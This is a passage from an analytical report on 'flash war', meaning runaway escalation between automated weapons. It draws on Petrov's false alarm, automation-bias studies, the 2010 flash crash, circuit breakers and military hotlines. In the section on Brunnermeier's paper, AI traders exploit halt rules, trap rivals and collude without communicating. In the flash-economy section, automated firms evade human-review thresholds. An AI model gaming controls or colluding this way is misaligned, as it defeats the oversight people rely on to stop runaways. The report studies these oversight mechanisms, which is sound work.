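Petrov doubted the warning because the system was new and showed only five missiles. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose he thought there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of an American attack that night, that only 1 attack in 100 would begin with just five missiles, and that there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the new system would report five missiles by mistake. The odds of a real attack against a false alarm would then be

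(1/10,000 × 1/100) ÷ 1/1,000 = 1 to 1,000.

If the screen had shown hundreds of missiles, as it would in perhaps half of all real attacks, and such a false alarm was equally likely, the odds would have been 1 to 20. Petrov would have had much weaker grounds for reporting a malfunction. A program that checks only whether the satellite's signal is strong enough would treat both warnings the same way.

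Petrov also had time. Missiles from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet ground radars would have detected them before they landed. The radars detected nothing. Petrov said in later interviews that he had not been certain, and had put the chances that the alarm was real at about even. The outcome was partly luck, since a different officer might have passed on the alarm, and a larger false alarm might have convinced Petrov.

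Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. If he had passed the warning to his superiors, Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to act on it without confirmation from the radars. The case shows that a person can stop a false alarm from going further, but it can't show that a war would have started otherwise.

Petrov and the Patriot crews faced similar warnings, but the army had trained the crews to trust the system, and they had about a minute to save themselves. A crew in a flash war would be in much the same position as the Patriot crews, or a worse one.

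### Who trusts a machine too much

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Experiments can measure how common the bias is, which single incidents can't show. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. After they gave an initial answer, some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and they could then change their answer. Some of the advice was wrong, so Horowitz and Kahn could see who accepted wrong advice from the AI and who ignored its correct advice.

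People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the people who knew most. A short training course could therefore make soldiers more prone to automation bias if it taught them enough to trust a system but not enough to recognise its failures.

The participants were members of the public, so trained operators might do better, although the Patriot crews' training had encouraged trust. The participants were also not under fire, and no opponent was trying to mislead them. The experiment is good evidence that the bias exists and varies with knowledge, but we can't infer from it how often an operator under attack would approve a bad recommendation.

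Lamparth and colleagues told some teams of experts that the new AI weapon was highly accurate and others that its accuracy was low. This had no detectable effect on the teams' recommendations, and neither did the crew's level of training. With only 48 teams, the researchers could have missed a modest effect. But a commander who sets the same rules for a reliable weapon and an unreliable one is doing little to account for the difference.

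Even people who know that a machine is wrong may struggle to stop it. Harvard's Davis Center describes a crisis exercise called Red Horizon in which an AI system began preparing to launch missiles around the world. The players recognised the error with about 40 seconds left. They couldn't recall a missile after launch, so a single specialist had to find each system on a map and cancel it by hand. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates a practical problem unrelated to bias, which is that people with the authority to halt a weapon also need a quick way to do it.

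### Decision aids in the war with Iran

The 2026 US-Israeli war with Iran is the most recent test of AI in targeting. Singer's figures for American strikes show that software can support a very high rate of attack.

These figures don't show how closely people checked each target. One strike every four minutes is an average for the whole American force. A single team reviewing every target in turn would have had four minutes for each, while a hundred teams working in parallel would have had more than six hours. Whether a shorter path from detection to strike leaves time for careful review therefore depends on the number of reviewers. The 20 seconds that Israeli reviewers reportedly spent on each of Lavender's targets in Gaza is more informative because it describes what one person did.

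The war supports the claim that decision aids speed up attacks, but it is weaker evidence for an escalation loop between two sides' machines. American drones and Iranian launch crews reacted to each other, sometimes within seconds, but people made the decisions on the Iranian side. Singer's account contains no exchange between two automated systems.

### An experiment on the loop itself

Each piece of evidence covers part of the mechanism.

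| Evidence | Do two sides react to each other? | Do responses outrun people? | Can people intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's wargame | Yes | Only as part of the game | Yes |
| CSIS's wargames | No, the rival follows a script | No | Yes |
| Rivera and colleagues; Payne | Yes | No | No |
| Patriot shootdowns | No | Nearly | Yes, but too late |
| Petrov's false alarm | No | No | Yes |
| 2026 war with Iran | Yes, but with people deciding on one side | At times | Yes |

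There is fairly good evidence that automated systems misread harmless events and that people often approve what a machine recommends. The evidence is much weaker on whether two such systems would turn one error into an escalating exchange. RAND's game is the only item in the table that combines all these elements, but it had to simulate the machines.

Researchers could run a direct test with simulated weapons. Two teams would each write control software for a simulated drone force without seeing the other's rules, as rival militaries would. The researchers would then put the two forces near each other and feed one a false sign of attack. Officers on each side would watch, able to stop only their own force.

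The most important thing to vary would be the delay between responses. The same software would answer within two seconds in some runs and wait two minutes in others. If speed is what makes automation dangerous, the fast runs should do much more damage before anyone halts them. If the damage is the same at both speeds, the problem lies in the rules or the officers, and slowing the software down would achieve little. Further runs could require officers to approve each response, which would show whether they refuse any.

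The researchers could also measure each side's response ratio from the records and check whether exchanges grow when the product of the two ratios exceeds one. Runs without a false alarm would show how often the forces start fighting for other reasons.

Such a study would need many pairs of teams, because repeating a match between the same two programs mostly produces the same result. League and Dawson make the same point about repeating games with one language model. If 30 independent pairs produced no runaway exchange, the true rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, since at that rate there is roughly a 4 percent chance (0.9^30) of seeing none. The same result from 300 pairs would make a rate above about 1 percent unlikely.

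The experiment could test both Scharre's claim that separately designed systems interact in ways their builders don't foresee and the sceptics' expectation that people would stop a clash before it spread. It couldn't show how likely an actual flash war is, because the teams' software might be more cautious or more aggressive than a real military's.

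## How markets halt a runaway, and why wars have no such halt

During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a futures exchange in Chicago paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover once trading resumed. Some writers on flash war would like a similar pause for weapons, but nobody has the power over two armies that the exchange had over its traders.

### The crash and the five-second pause

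Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together. Their *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010) divides it into two liquidity crises, one in index futures and one in individual shares. In a liquidity crisis, so few people are willing to trade that even a modest sale moves the price a long way.

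The trouble started at 2:32 p.m. in New York, when a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The European debt crisis had already put the market under stress that day, according to CNNMoney (2010). The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

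High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. They rarely hold anything for long, so they soon tried to sell, often to one another. In 14 seconds of this "hot potato" trading, they exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to official figures reported in the trade press (FOW, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*).

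Passing contracts around raised the trading volume, and the selling program responded by sending more sell orders. If each contract it sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute, its 9 percent share of that volume would be more than one contract, and its sales would grow every minute. An exchange of fire grows in the same way when the two response ratios multiply to more than one.

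*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that the E-mini fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 there were offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment the Chicago exchange's software paused trading, as it does when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise push the price out of a set range. For the E-mini, that range was six index points, or roughly half a percent.

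For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then held an auction to set a single restart price, as it does at the start of each trading day. Prices steadied, and the E-mini rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes.

The timing suggests that the five-second pause helped, although buyers might have returned at that price anyway. Nobody could have worked out what was happening in five seconds, so if the pause did help, it was probably because buy orders could build up without the fastest sellers taking each one as it arrived. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend using such pauses more often.

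The pause covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling. Some traded at "stub quotes", placeholder prices such as one cent that dealers post without expecting anyone to accept them. Minutes of a meeting the SEC and CFTC (2010) held later that month describe a share that stayed at such a price for at least ten seconds. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40.

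By 3:08 most prices were back to normal. The exchanges then used their rules on "clearly erroneous" trades to cancel those made at prices at least 60 percent away from normal. They let the other trades stand, so an investor who had sold at half price had to accept the loss.

### What fast traders did and did not cause

Kirilenko and colleagues, who could see the trades of every account in the E-mini market, concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. Writers on AI often attribute the crash to trading programs. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls high-frequency algorithms its primary drivers, and Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, write that algorithms operating without enough oversight caused it.

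Of more than 15,000 accounts, 16 were classed as high-frequency traders based on how they traded. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers, who also profit by buying and reselling, never held more than 1,500. The two groups could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts even if they had kept everything they bought.

In the version of the paper later published in the *Journal of Finance*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared the fast traders' behaviour during the crash with their behaviour over the three days before. The relationship between the fast traders' holdings and the price had not changed, whereas for the slower market makers it had. The fast programs therefore showed no sign of malfunction and traded as they did every day, but the market could no longer absorb their trading.

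The fast traders often took the last few contracts available at a price just before it moved, ahead of slower traders. This speeds up price changes slightly on a calm day, but on 6 May it used up buy orders that were already scarce. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell sharply as they sold.

These findings come from completed trades, so they reveal little about orders that traders placed and then withdrew. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

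The crash supports Scharre's worry that automated systems can interact badly even when none of them is faulty. It supports more weakly the idea that a tiny error could start a runaway, because this one began with an unusually large sale that people had ordered. The selling program's 9 percent rule was also crude, and a version that stopped selling below a certain price would have weakened the loop.

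### The brakes in use now

The United States already had a market-wide circuit breaker during the flash crash of 2010. The New York Stock Exchange had introduced the first one after the crash of October 1987. But the breaker did not trigger, because it required the Dow Jones index to fall at least 10 percent and the Dow fell a little over 9 percent. Regulators have since lowered the market-wide thresholds and added circuit breakers for single shares. The table gives the main American thresholds for regular trading hours.

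| Brake | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price band, shares of large companies | 5 percent above or below the average price of the past five minutes | No trades outside the band; a five-minute pause if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds |
| Price band, most other shares | 10 percent above or below the same average | As above |
| Market-wide halt, level 1 | S&P 500 down 7 percent from the previous day's close | 15-minute halt |
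| Market-wide halt, level 2 | Down 13 percent | 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | Down 20 percent | Market closes for the day |

The bands are wider for shares that cost $3 or less, and for some shares near the end of the day. Trades outside the bands are prohibited, so a healthy company's shares can no longer drop to one cent within seconds. Levels 1 and 2 do not apply after 3:25 p.m.

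Trading firms also have kill switches, which cancel all of a firm's orders and block new ones. A 2010 SEC rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before sending them and to block any that exceed preset limits. The European Union requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately.

Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had no working switch to cut off its trading system when a faulty software update caused it to make about 4 million unintended trades in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The firm lost more than $460 million. Its engineers guessed at the cause and removed the new software from the servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse. They would have done better to cut the system off before looking for the fault.

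### How the brakes have performed

On 24 August 2015, after steep falls in China, American shares opened sharply lower. Exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which own a basket of shares and trade like a share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning they often couldn't tell what the basket was worth, because some of its shares had not opened or were also paused. Pauses meant to calm each security separately had made it harder to price them together, and some funds fell much further than the shares they owned.

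The market-wide breaker had its main test in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic reached the United States and Europe. It halted trading for 15 minutes each on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. A short halt can't change bad news, and the S&P 500 still ended 16 March about 12 percent lower. But the market reopened in good order each time and never reached the second threshold.

China had a much worse experience with its market-wide breaker, which came into force on 4 January 2016. The breaker halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved 5 percent and closed the market for the day if it moved 7 percent. The index reached both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators withdrew the breaker from the following day.

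Many observers blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so help to cause it. Suppose an index is down 4.5 percent and an investor plans to sell shares that afternoon. A halt at 5 percent might prevent the sale, so the investor sells now, which pushes the index closer to 5 percent and prompts others to sell too. In China, anyone still holding shares after the first halt knew that a further fall of 2 percentage points would stop trading until the next day. On both days, the index fell that far within minutes of trading resuming.

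In American markets, the first and second thresholds are 6 percentage points apart. An industry working group that studied the halts of March 2020 reported no significant magnet effect. The difference from China suggests that the spacing of the thresholds matters, but Chinese investors also had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency.

### Brunnermeier's argument that the brakes are partly an illusion

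In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a paper for the annual meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier doubts that these brakes would work as well on AI traders. He accepts that circuit breakers have helped contain flash crashes by giving people time to agree on what was going on and letting slower investors come in and buy.

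He worries about what he calls asymmetric understanding. An AI trader can learn from human writing and behaviour how people will react, while people may have no way to understand the AI's strategy. Such a trader could exploit the halt rule by strengthening the magnet effect, triggering a halt when it would trap a rival, or preparing for the auction that follows.

He worries more about kill switches. Suddenly turning off AI trading would interrupt hedges, which are trades that offset the risk of other trades, and could force investors to sell assets to cover their losses. It would also remove the programs that do most of the buying and selling. Once a society depended on these programs, human traders could not replace them, just as cash could not replace electronic payments overnight. In this sense, he calls circuit breakers and kill switches "partly an illusion".

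Exploiting a halt costs money. Suppose an AI trader sells 50,000 shares to push a small company's price from $20 to $18, the edge of its band, and gets $19 a share on average. If the price returns to $20 after the pause, buying the shares back costs $50,000 more than the sale brought in. The trader profits only if it makes more than that elsewhere, for instance because a rival could not sell during the pause. Moving the whole S&P 500 by 7 percent would cost far more. But Brunnermeier notes that many AI traders might learn to act together without communicating, and then no single trader would stand out as the manipulator.

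The crash of 2010 also suggests that people may not need to understand a crash to stop it. Most prices had recovered within the hour, but the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final findings to 30 September, almost five months later. The Chicago exchange could stop matching the programs' orders without knowing why they were selling, and a halt stops all trading on an exchange, however clever the traders are.

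Buyers needed a reason to think the new prices were wrong, and in 2010 they had one because they could compare them with prices from half an hour earlier. Brunnermeier expects people to be much less willing to buy when prices are falling if AI traders set those prices for reasons nobody can understand. A halt would still stop the fall for a while, but there might be no buyers when trading resumed.

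His case against kill switches depends on how many traders they turn off. Kirilenko and colleagues counted about 15 high-frequency traders active in the E-mini on the three days before the crash, who together made up 34 percent of trading. The average firm accounted for a little over 2 percent, and others could easily have filled the gap if one had shut down. Turning off all 15 at once would have removed about a third of trading. A kill switch is useful for stopping one faulty firm, but using it on every AI trader together could cause the crisis it is meant to stop.

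Brunnermeier proposes keeping a separate, slower market for people. If regulators had to shut down the AI market, essential trading could move to the human one, where traders would have kept their skills. Splitting the market would make trading more expensive on ordinary days. He stresses that the proposal is for an extreme case and that he expects AI to do finance more good than harm overall.

### What a halt depends on

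The Chicago pause worked because a single operator ran the market. The exchange stopped everyone at the same instant, so no trader had to agree to the pause, trust that the others would stop, or risk losing out by stopping first.

Traders on an exchange are anonymous to one another, but the exchange knows which account placed each order. This let investigators sort through 15,000 accounts afterwards, and it lets an exchange block one faulty firm while the rest carry on. Everyone also sees the same price and accepts it as the market price, even if they think it is wrong. Exchanges can undo trades, within limits. After Knight's accident they cancelled trades in only six stocks, and the firm had to bear most of its losses.

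The table compares these conditions with a war and with the flash economy in Critch's story.

| Condition | Stock exchange | War | Flash economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator who can stop everyone | The exchange | None | None, though governments control some of the firms |
| Identified participants | Yes, to the exchange | Often, but less so in cyberspace | Only some |
| Shared measure of trouble | The price | None | None that would show trouble early |
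| Power to undo what happened | For the worst trades | None for deaths | For some contracts, but hardly for mines and factories |

Whittlestone and Clarke think that a runaway between weapons could be worse than one in finance because no overarching authority can enforce a failsafe. The United Nations Security Council sometimes demands a ceasefire, but it doesn't control the weapons, and five countries can veto its decisions. In practice, each side can stop only its own weapons. If Blue stops first, it may lose forces it would have kept by continuing to fire.

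The two sides in a war also have no shared measure like a price. After a false alarm, each side believes the other attacked first, so their counts of hostile acts differ. In a cyber conflict, they may not even agree on who is taking part.

### Automated firms that deal outside an exchange

The DAOs in Critch's flash economy deal directly with companies, so there is no central point through which every deal must pass. Halting trading on the New York Stock Exchange would interrupt their share dealing, but they could still hire builders and order robots. The nearest substitutes for a central point are banks, courts and the companies that rent out computing power. Each can stop some deals, but only within its own country or among its own customers.

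A circuit breaker also needs a visible sign of trouble. Market-wide halts react to a fall in prices, but the flash economy looks like a boom for most of its first year. A government could choose a different trigger, such as the share of all contracts that no person has read. It would first have to identify those contracts, but the DAOs operate partly through anonymous websites. DAOs could also get around any threshold with the tricks Brunnermeier describes. A DAO could rush through its most important contracts just before a halt, or pay people to glance at each contract.

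A court can cancel a contract for a mine, but it can't put the ore back. Digital payments might be easier to reverse, as a 2016 theft suggests. A thief exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and took roughly $50 million. Ethereum has no operator who could cancel the transfer, but its developers released software that returned the money, and most users adopted it about a month after the theft. The rest kept using the old records as a separate currency.

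The users undid a theft without any central authority, but they had several weeks to do it because the fund's rules kept the thief from withdrawing the money at once. Most of them also agreed that something bad had happened, whereas in the flash economy people agree on that only after the factories are built.

### What an automatic ceasefire would require

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law accepts that combat has no central control and proposes a treaty to make up for it. Governments would agree on an "escalation metric", which might combine the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use. Every autonomous weapon and decision aid would contain a circuit breaker. If the metric rose too fast, the breakers would pause or scale back attacks on all sides but leave surveillance running so that commanders could see what was happening.

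One advantage is that the governments would only have to agree on when the weapons must stop. They wouldn't have to show each other their algorithms, just as an exchange can halt trading without access to its customers' programs.

The trigger for a pause would be hard to design. Suppose a treaty requires both sides to pause once they have fired 50 weapons between them. If Blue's sensors count 46 and Red's count 53, Red stops while Blue continues. The treaty could instead require both to stop as soon as either reported 50, but then either side could falsely report 50 when it was losing or jam the signal when it was winning. A neutral country's sensors might provide a single count if both sides trusted them and neither destroyed them.

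Weapons already in flight are another difficulty. A drone that flies at 25 metres per second takes more than 13 minutes to cover 20 kilometres. If Red launched one just before the pause and couldn't recall it, it might hit Blue long after both sides had stopped firing. Blue's system would have to classify this as an attack launched before the pause, not a violation. The treaty could require drones to turn back or crash during a pause, but a missile may be unable to do either.

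Each side would also worry that the other might ignore the pause. If Red could destroy 2 percent of Blue's original force every second while Blue held its fire, Blue would lose a tenth of its force in five seconds and all of it in 50. A government might therefore refuse a long pause but accept a very short one, especially if its weapons could still shoot down incoming drones. Five seconds was enough in Chicago because the exchange restarted trading under different rules. A ceasefire could copy this by keeping weapons from firing after the pause unless a person ordered them to resume. Commanders would then have as much time to understand the situation as both sides were willing to give them, rather than only five seconds.

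The magnet effect could be worse in war than in a market. A commander who expects a pause after the fiftieth shot has reason to use the most powerful weapons early. An aggressor could also provoke a pause to prevent a counterattack, then move in ground troops whose actions the metric does not count. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law recognises that a breaker could favour aggressors. It suggests a metric that also counts subtler aggression and rules that still allow a proportionate defence, and it accepts that defenders might lose some ground. A country that expected to lose ground would have little reason to sign.

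The center cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of declared stockpiles, as a precedent for such a treaty. Those inspectors deal with factories and tonnes of chemicals that are difficult to hide, but a circuit breaker is a few lines of software that its owner could remove shortly after an inspection.

A simpler option, which needs no treaty, is for a government to limit its own weapons as a trading firm limits its own orders. Blue could let its border force fire at most 20 shots before an officer has to authorise more. If Red did the same, a false alarm could lead to at most 40 shots before people took over. Even if Red did not, Blue's limit would interrupt the loop, since Red's weapons would soon have no new fire to answer. The risk is that in a real attack, Blue would have to rely on its officers to respond in time.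 Blue could reduce this risk by exempting weapons that only shoot down incoming fire.

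## Hotlines and confidence-building measures between militaries

Rival governments rely on talking to each other during a crisis and on rules they agreed on beforehand, because nobody has the power to halt both armies at once. Both methods took their modern form in the Cold War, when messages between leaders could take half a day. They have helped in some crises, but in others one side ignored them.

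### What the tools assume

A hotline saves two governments time finding a channel and proving that a message is genuine. The equipment stays switched on, and staff at both ends test it regularly. The line gives the listener no way to verify what the caller says, and it doesn't oblige the listener to act on it.

A hotline call can end a clash only if each government knows whom it is fighting, and the victim of a cyberattack may not know. The person who answers must command the forces involved or be able to quickly reach someone who does. Both governments must want to avoid a wider war, and the fighting must be slow enough for them to finish talking while the call can still make a difference.

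Confidence-building measures work mainly before a crisis. If Red announces a missile test, Blue's radar crew already has an innocent explanation when the missile appears. The two sides still have to know each other and want to avoid war, but nobody has to answer a hotline call in the minutes after the missile is detected.

### From telegrams to a direct line

On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a long letter proposing a way to end the crisis. It took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full, because the American embassy in Moscow had to translate it, encode it and send it in parts. Before Kennedy had replied, a second, tougher letter arrived, also demanding the removal of American missiles from Turkey. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled handing his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger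 on a bicycle. When Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba, Moscow broadcast his answer by radio to save time.

On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August. It was a pair of teleprinter links, although it is popularly pictured as a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiver translated. Written messages were less likely to be misunderstood than a hurried conversation through interpreters, and they gave leaders time to consult advisers. At about 65 words a minute, a 3,000-word letter, roughly the length of Khrushchev's, would have taken about 45 minutes to send.

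The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Operators exchanged test messages every hour, which mattered because accidents on land occasionally cut the cable. In 1971 the two countries agreed to add satellite links, which came into service in 1978.

The hotline's first serious use was in the Six-Day War of June 1967, between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, wrote to President Johnson on the first morning, and the two sides exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and killed 34 of its crew. The American navy sent aircraft towards the ship. Soviet forces nearby could have mistaken these aircraft for the start of an American intervention, so Johnson told Kosygin that they were only going to investigate.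 Kosygin replied that he had passed the message on to Egypt's president.

Two days later, on 10 June, Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria. Johnson answered calmly but moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast. Israel and Syria stopped fighting that day. The hotline had helped to explain the flight of 8 June, but it also let Kosygin deliver a threat faster. Both leaders wanted to stay out of a war that other countries were fighting, which made their task easier than it would be for two governments whose weapons were already firing at each other.

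### Calls that went unanswered

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. American officials telephoned their Chinese counterparts after the collision but for hours could not reach anyone willing to talk, even though the two countries had agreed three years earlier to set up a hotline between their presidents.

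The United States and China added a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, but it did not get the two sides talking in February 2023. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on 4 February, Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked to speak to China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call. China had suspended several other military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two presidents agreed to restore them.

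These failures had more to do with politics than equipment. A Chinese officer who answers before the party leadership has chosen a position may say something the leadership later has to disown. Refusing a call is also a way to protest. American officials tend to see a hotline as a safety device that should work even when relations are bad, while Chinese officials have often treated contact as something the other side must earn.

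The unanswered calls in 2001 and 2023 did not lead to fighting. Both times, the violence was over before anyone called, and no weapon was set to respond. An unanswered call would be more dangerous during an automated exchange, because Blue's leaders could mistake the silence for a decision to continue.

### India and Pakistan

On the evening of 9 March 2022 an Indian cruise missile, apparently a BrahMos, flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. According to Pakistan's military, it travelled 124 kilometres inside the country in 3 minutes and 44 seconds. It carried no warhead and killed nobody.

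The Indian and Pakistani armies have had a hotline between their directors general of military operations since 1971, but India did not use it to warn Pakistan. India acknowledged the launch only on 11 March, after Pakistan had made it public, and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. An Indian inquiry later found that officers had not followed standard procedures, and the air force dismissed three of them that August. A 2005 agreement requires both countries to announce ballistic missile tests, but it doesn't cover cruise missiles.

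Pakistan tracked the missile and did not fire back. India did not use the hotline to explain the missile, so much depended on the judgment and restraint of Pakistani officers. It helped that there was only one missile and that relations were fairly calm at the time. At one response every two seconds, two automated forces could have exchanged 112 responses while the missile was over Pakistan.

The same line did carry a call in May 2025. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Four days of fighting with missiles, artillery and large numbers of drones followed. According to India's foreign secretary, Pakistan's director general called his Indian counterpart at 3:35 p.m. Indian time on 10 May, and they agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. Within hours, each side accused the other of violations, but the fighting then died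 down, and the two officers spoke again on 12 May.

Accounts differ on how much the hotline call contributed to the ceasefire. President Trump announced the ceasefire and claimed to have brokered it, while India maintained that the two armies had settled it directly. Foreign officials had also spent days urging both governments to stop fighting. The call at least set a single time for both armies to stop, so neither had to stop first and hope the other would follow. The hotline had been available throughout the four days of fighting, but it became useful only once both governments were ready to stop.

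### A call against a two-second response

The Indian and Pakistani officers allowed 85 minutes between their call and the ceasefire. Suppose Blue and Red are much faster. Blue's commander takes 2 minutes to understand what is happening, 5 to reach Red's commander and 5 to agree with him through an interpreter. Both commanders then need 3 minutes to get the order to their units, for a total of 15 minutes.

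The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the first act is a single missile, each response is 1.2 times as large as the act before it, and each side has 1,000 missiles.

| Time between responses | Responses within 15 minutes | Missiles fired by both sides before the order takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 450 in theory | Both run out after little more than a minute |
| 30 seconds | 30 | About 1,400 |
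| 2 minutes | 7 | About 16 |
| 6 hours | 0 | 1 |

A call therefore can't interrupt an exchange that lasts seconds. Even if Blue's and Red's commanders were already on the telephone, they would still need 2 minutes to understand the situation and 3 to pass on the order. But a call is very useful if responses come every 2 minutes, as they might if a commander had to approve each one.

A call can also help after a fast exchange has ended. Once both border forces have used up their weapons, the leaders have hours to decide whether to send bombers. Blue could tell Red that a sensor had mistaken sunlight for a launch, and the two could agree to ground their aircraft and leave their launchers empty while they investigate.

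Red would need some reason to believe this. In 1967 the Soviet navy could watch where the American aircraft went. Blue's strongest evidence would be its sensor records and the rules its software followed, but it has good reason to keep these from Red. Blue could show them to a neutral country instead. Or it could weaken its own position in a way Red could observe, such as by pulling its remaining launchers back from the border.

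Leaders can also use a hotline before any shooting starts. If tension rises over a border, Blue might promise to keep its drones 10 kilometres back until the morning and ask Red to do the same. Both sides' drones would then operate under limits that people had chosen for that crisis.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and pointed guns at each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS *Walker* scraped against Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

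On 25 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Their ships had to stay far enough apart to prevent collisions, avoid hindering each other's formations and announce their manoeuvres with agreed signals. Crews could no longer simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Each navy would warn of dangerous exercises three to five days ahead. Naval attachés exchanged information after an incident, and officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

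Sean Lynn-Jones (1985), in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*, credited the agreement with reducing dangerous incidents. It did not limit the number or type of ships, so neither navy had to give up anything it valued much. Both navies had also seen their own crews in danger. Naval officers held the annual meetings away from the press, so they could admit mistakes without publicly embarrassing their governments.

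The agreement did not prevent a deliberate confrontation in February 1988, when two Soviet ships bumped the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The Americans believed they had a right to pass through, a question the agreement had not settled. Such rules deal with accidents and showing off, but they can't resolve a dispute that one side is prepared to use force over.

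The agreement could not be extended to machines just by adding the word "autonomous", because it relies on captains to judge what is safe. It sets no minimum distance between ships because the two sides could not agree on one. A crewless boat needs an instruction that software can follow, such as staying 500 metres away. A published minimum distance would make violations easier to prove and let engineers test for compliance, but a rival could exploit it. If a rule made Blue's boats back away whenever anything came within 500 metres, Red could use a few fishing vessels to drive them out of a channel.

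### Warnings about launches

Another Cold War agreement, a treaty of 30 September 1971, dealt more directly with false alarms. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They also had to report unidentified objects that their warning systems detected, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Each had to give advance notice of missile tests that would extend beyond its own territory towards the other country. The treaty named the hotline as the channel for urgent messages.

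Announcing launches makes unannounced ones more alarming. Suppose that over ten years Blue tests 100 missiles and has a 1 percent chance of launching an attack. If Blue announces nothing, the odds that a given launch is an attack are 0.01 to 100, or 1 to 10,000. If Blue announces 99 of the tests and an attack would come without notice, the odds for an unannounced launch are 0.01 to 1, or 1 to 100. A test whose warning fails to arrive can therefore be more dangerous than if the two sides had never exchanged warnings.

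On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the crews of Russia's warning radars. They reported a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for the first time that is publicly known. Within minutes it became clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

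When weapons are automated, advance notice of a military test may need to reach the software that controls them. If Blue's diplomats tell Red that Blue will test a drone swarm on Thursday, the message helps only if Red's officers change the settings of their border defences before then. They may not want to, since Blue could announce a harmless test as cover for an attack.

### Proposals for autonomous weapons

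*AI and International Stability* (Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, 2021) adapts these Cold War ideas to military AI. Its most ambitious proposal is an international agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 agreement. It would set expectations for how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles behave near those of other countries, and give governments a way to respond when one did something unexpected. Governments could notify each other when such systems were operating nearby or had malfunctioned.

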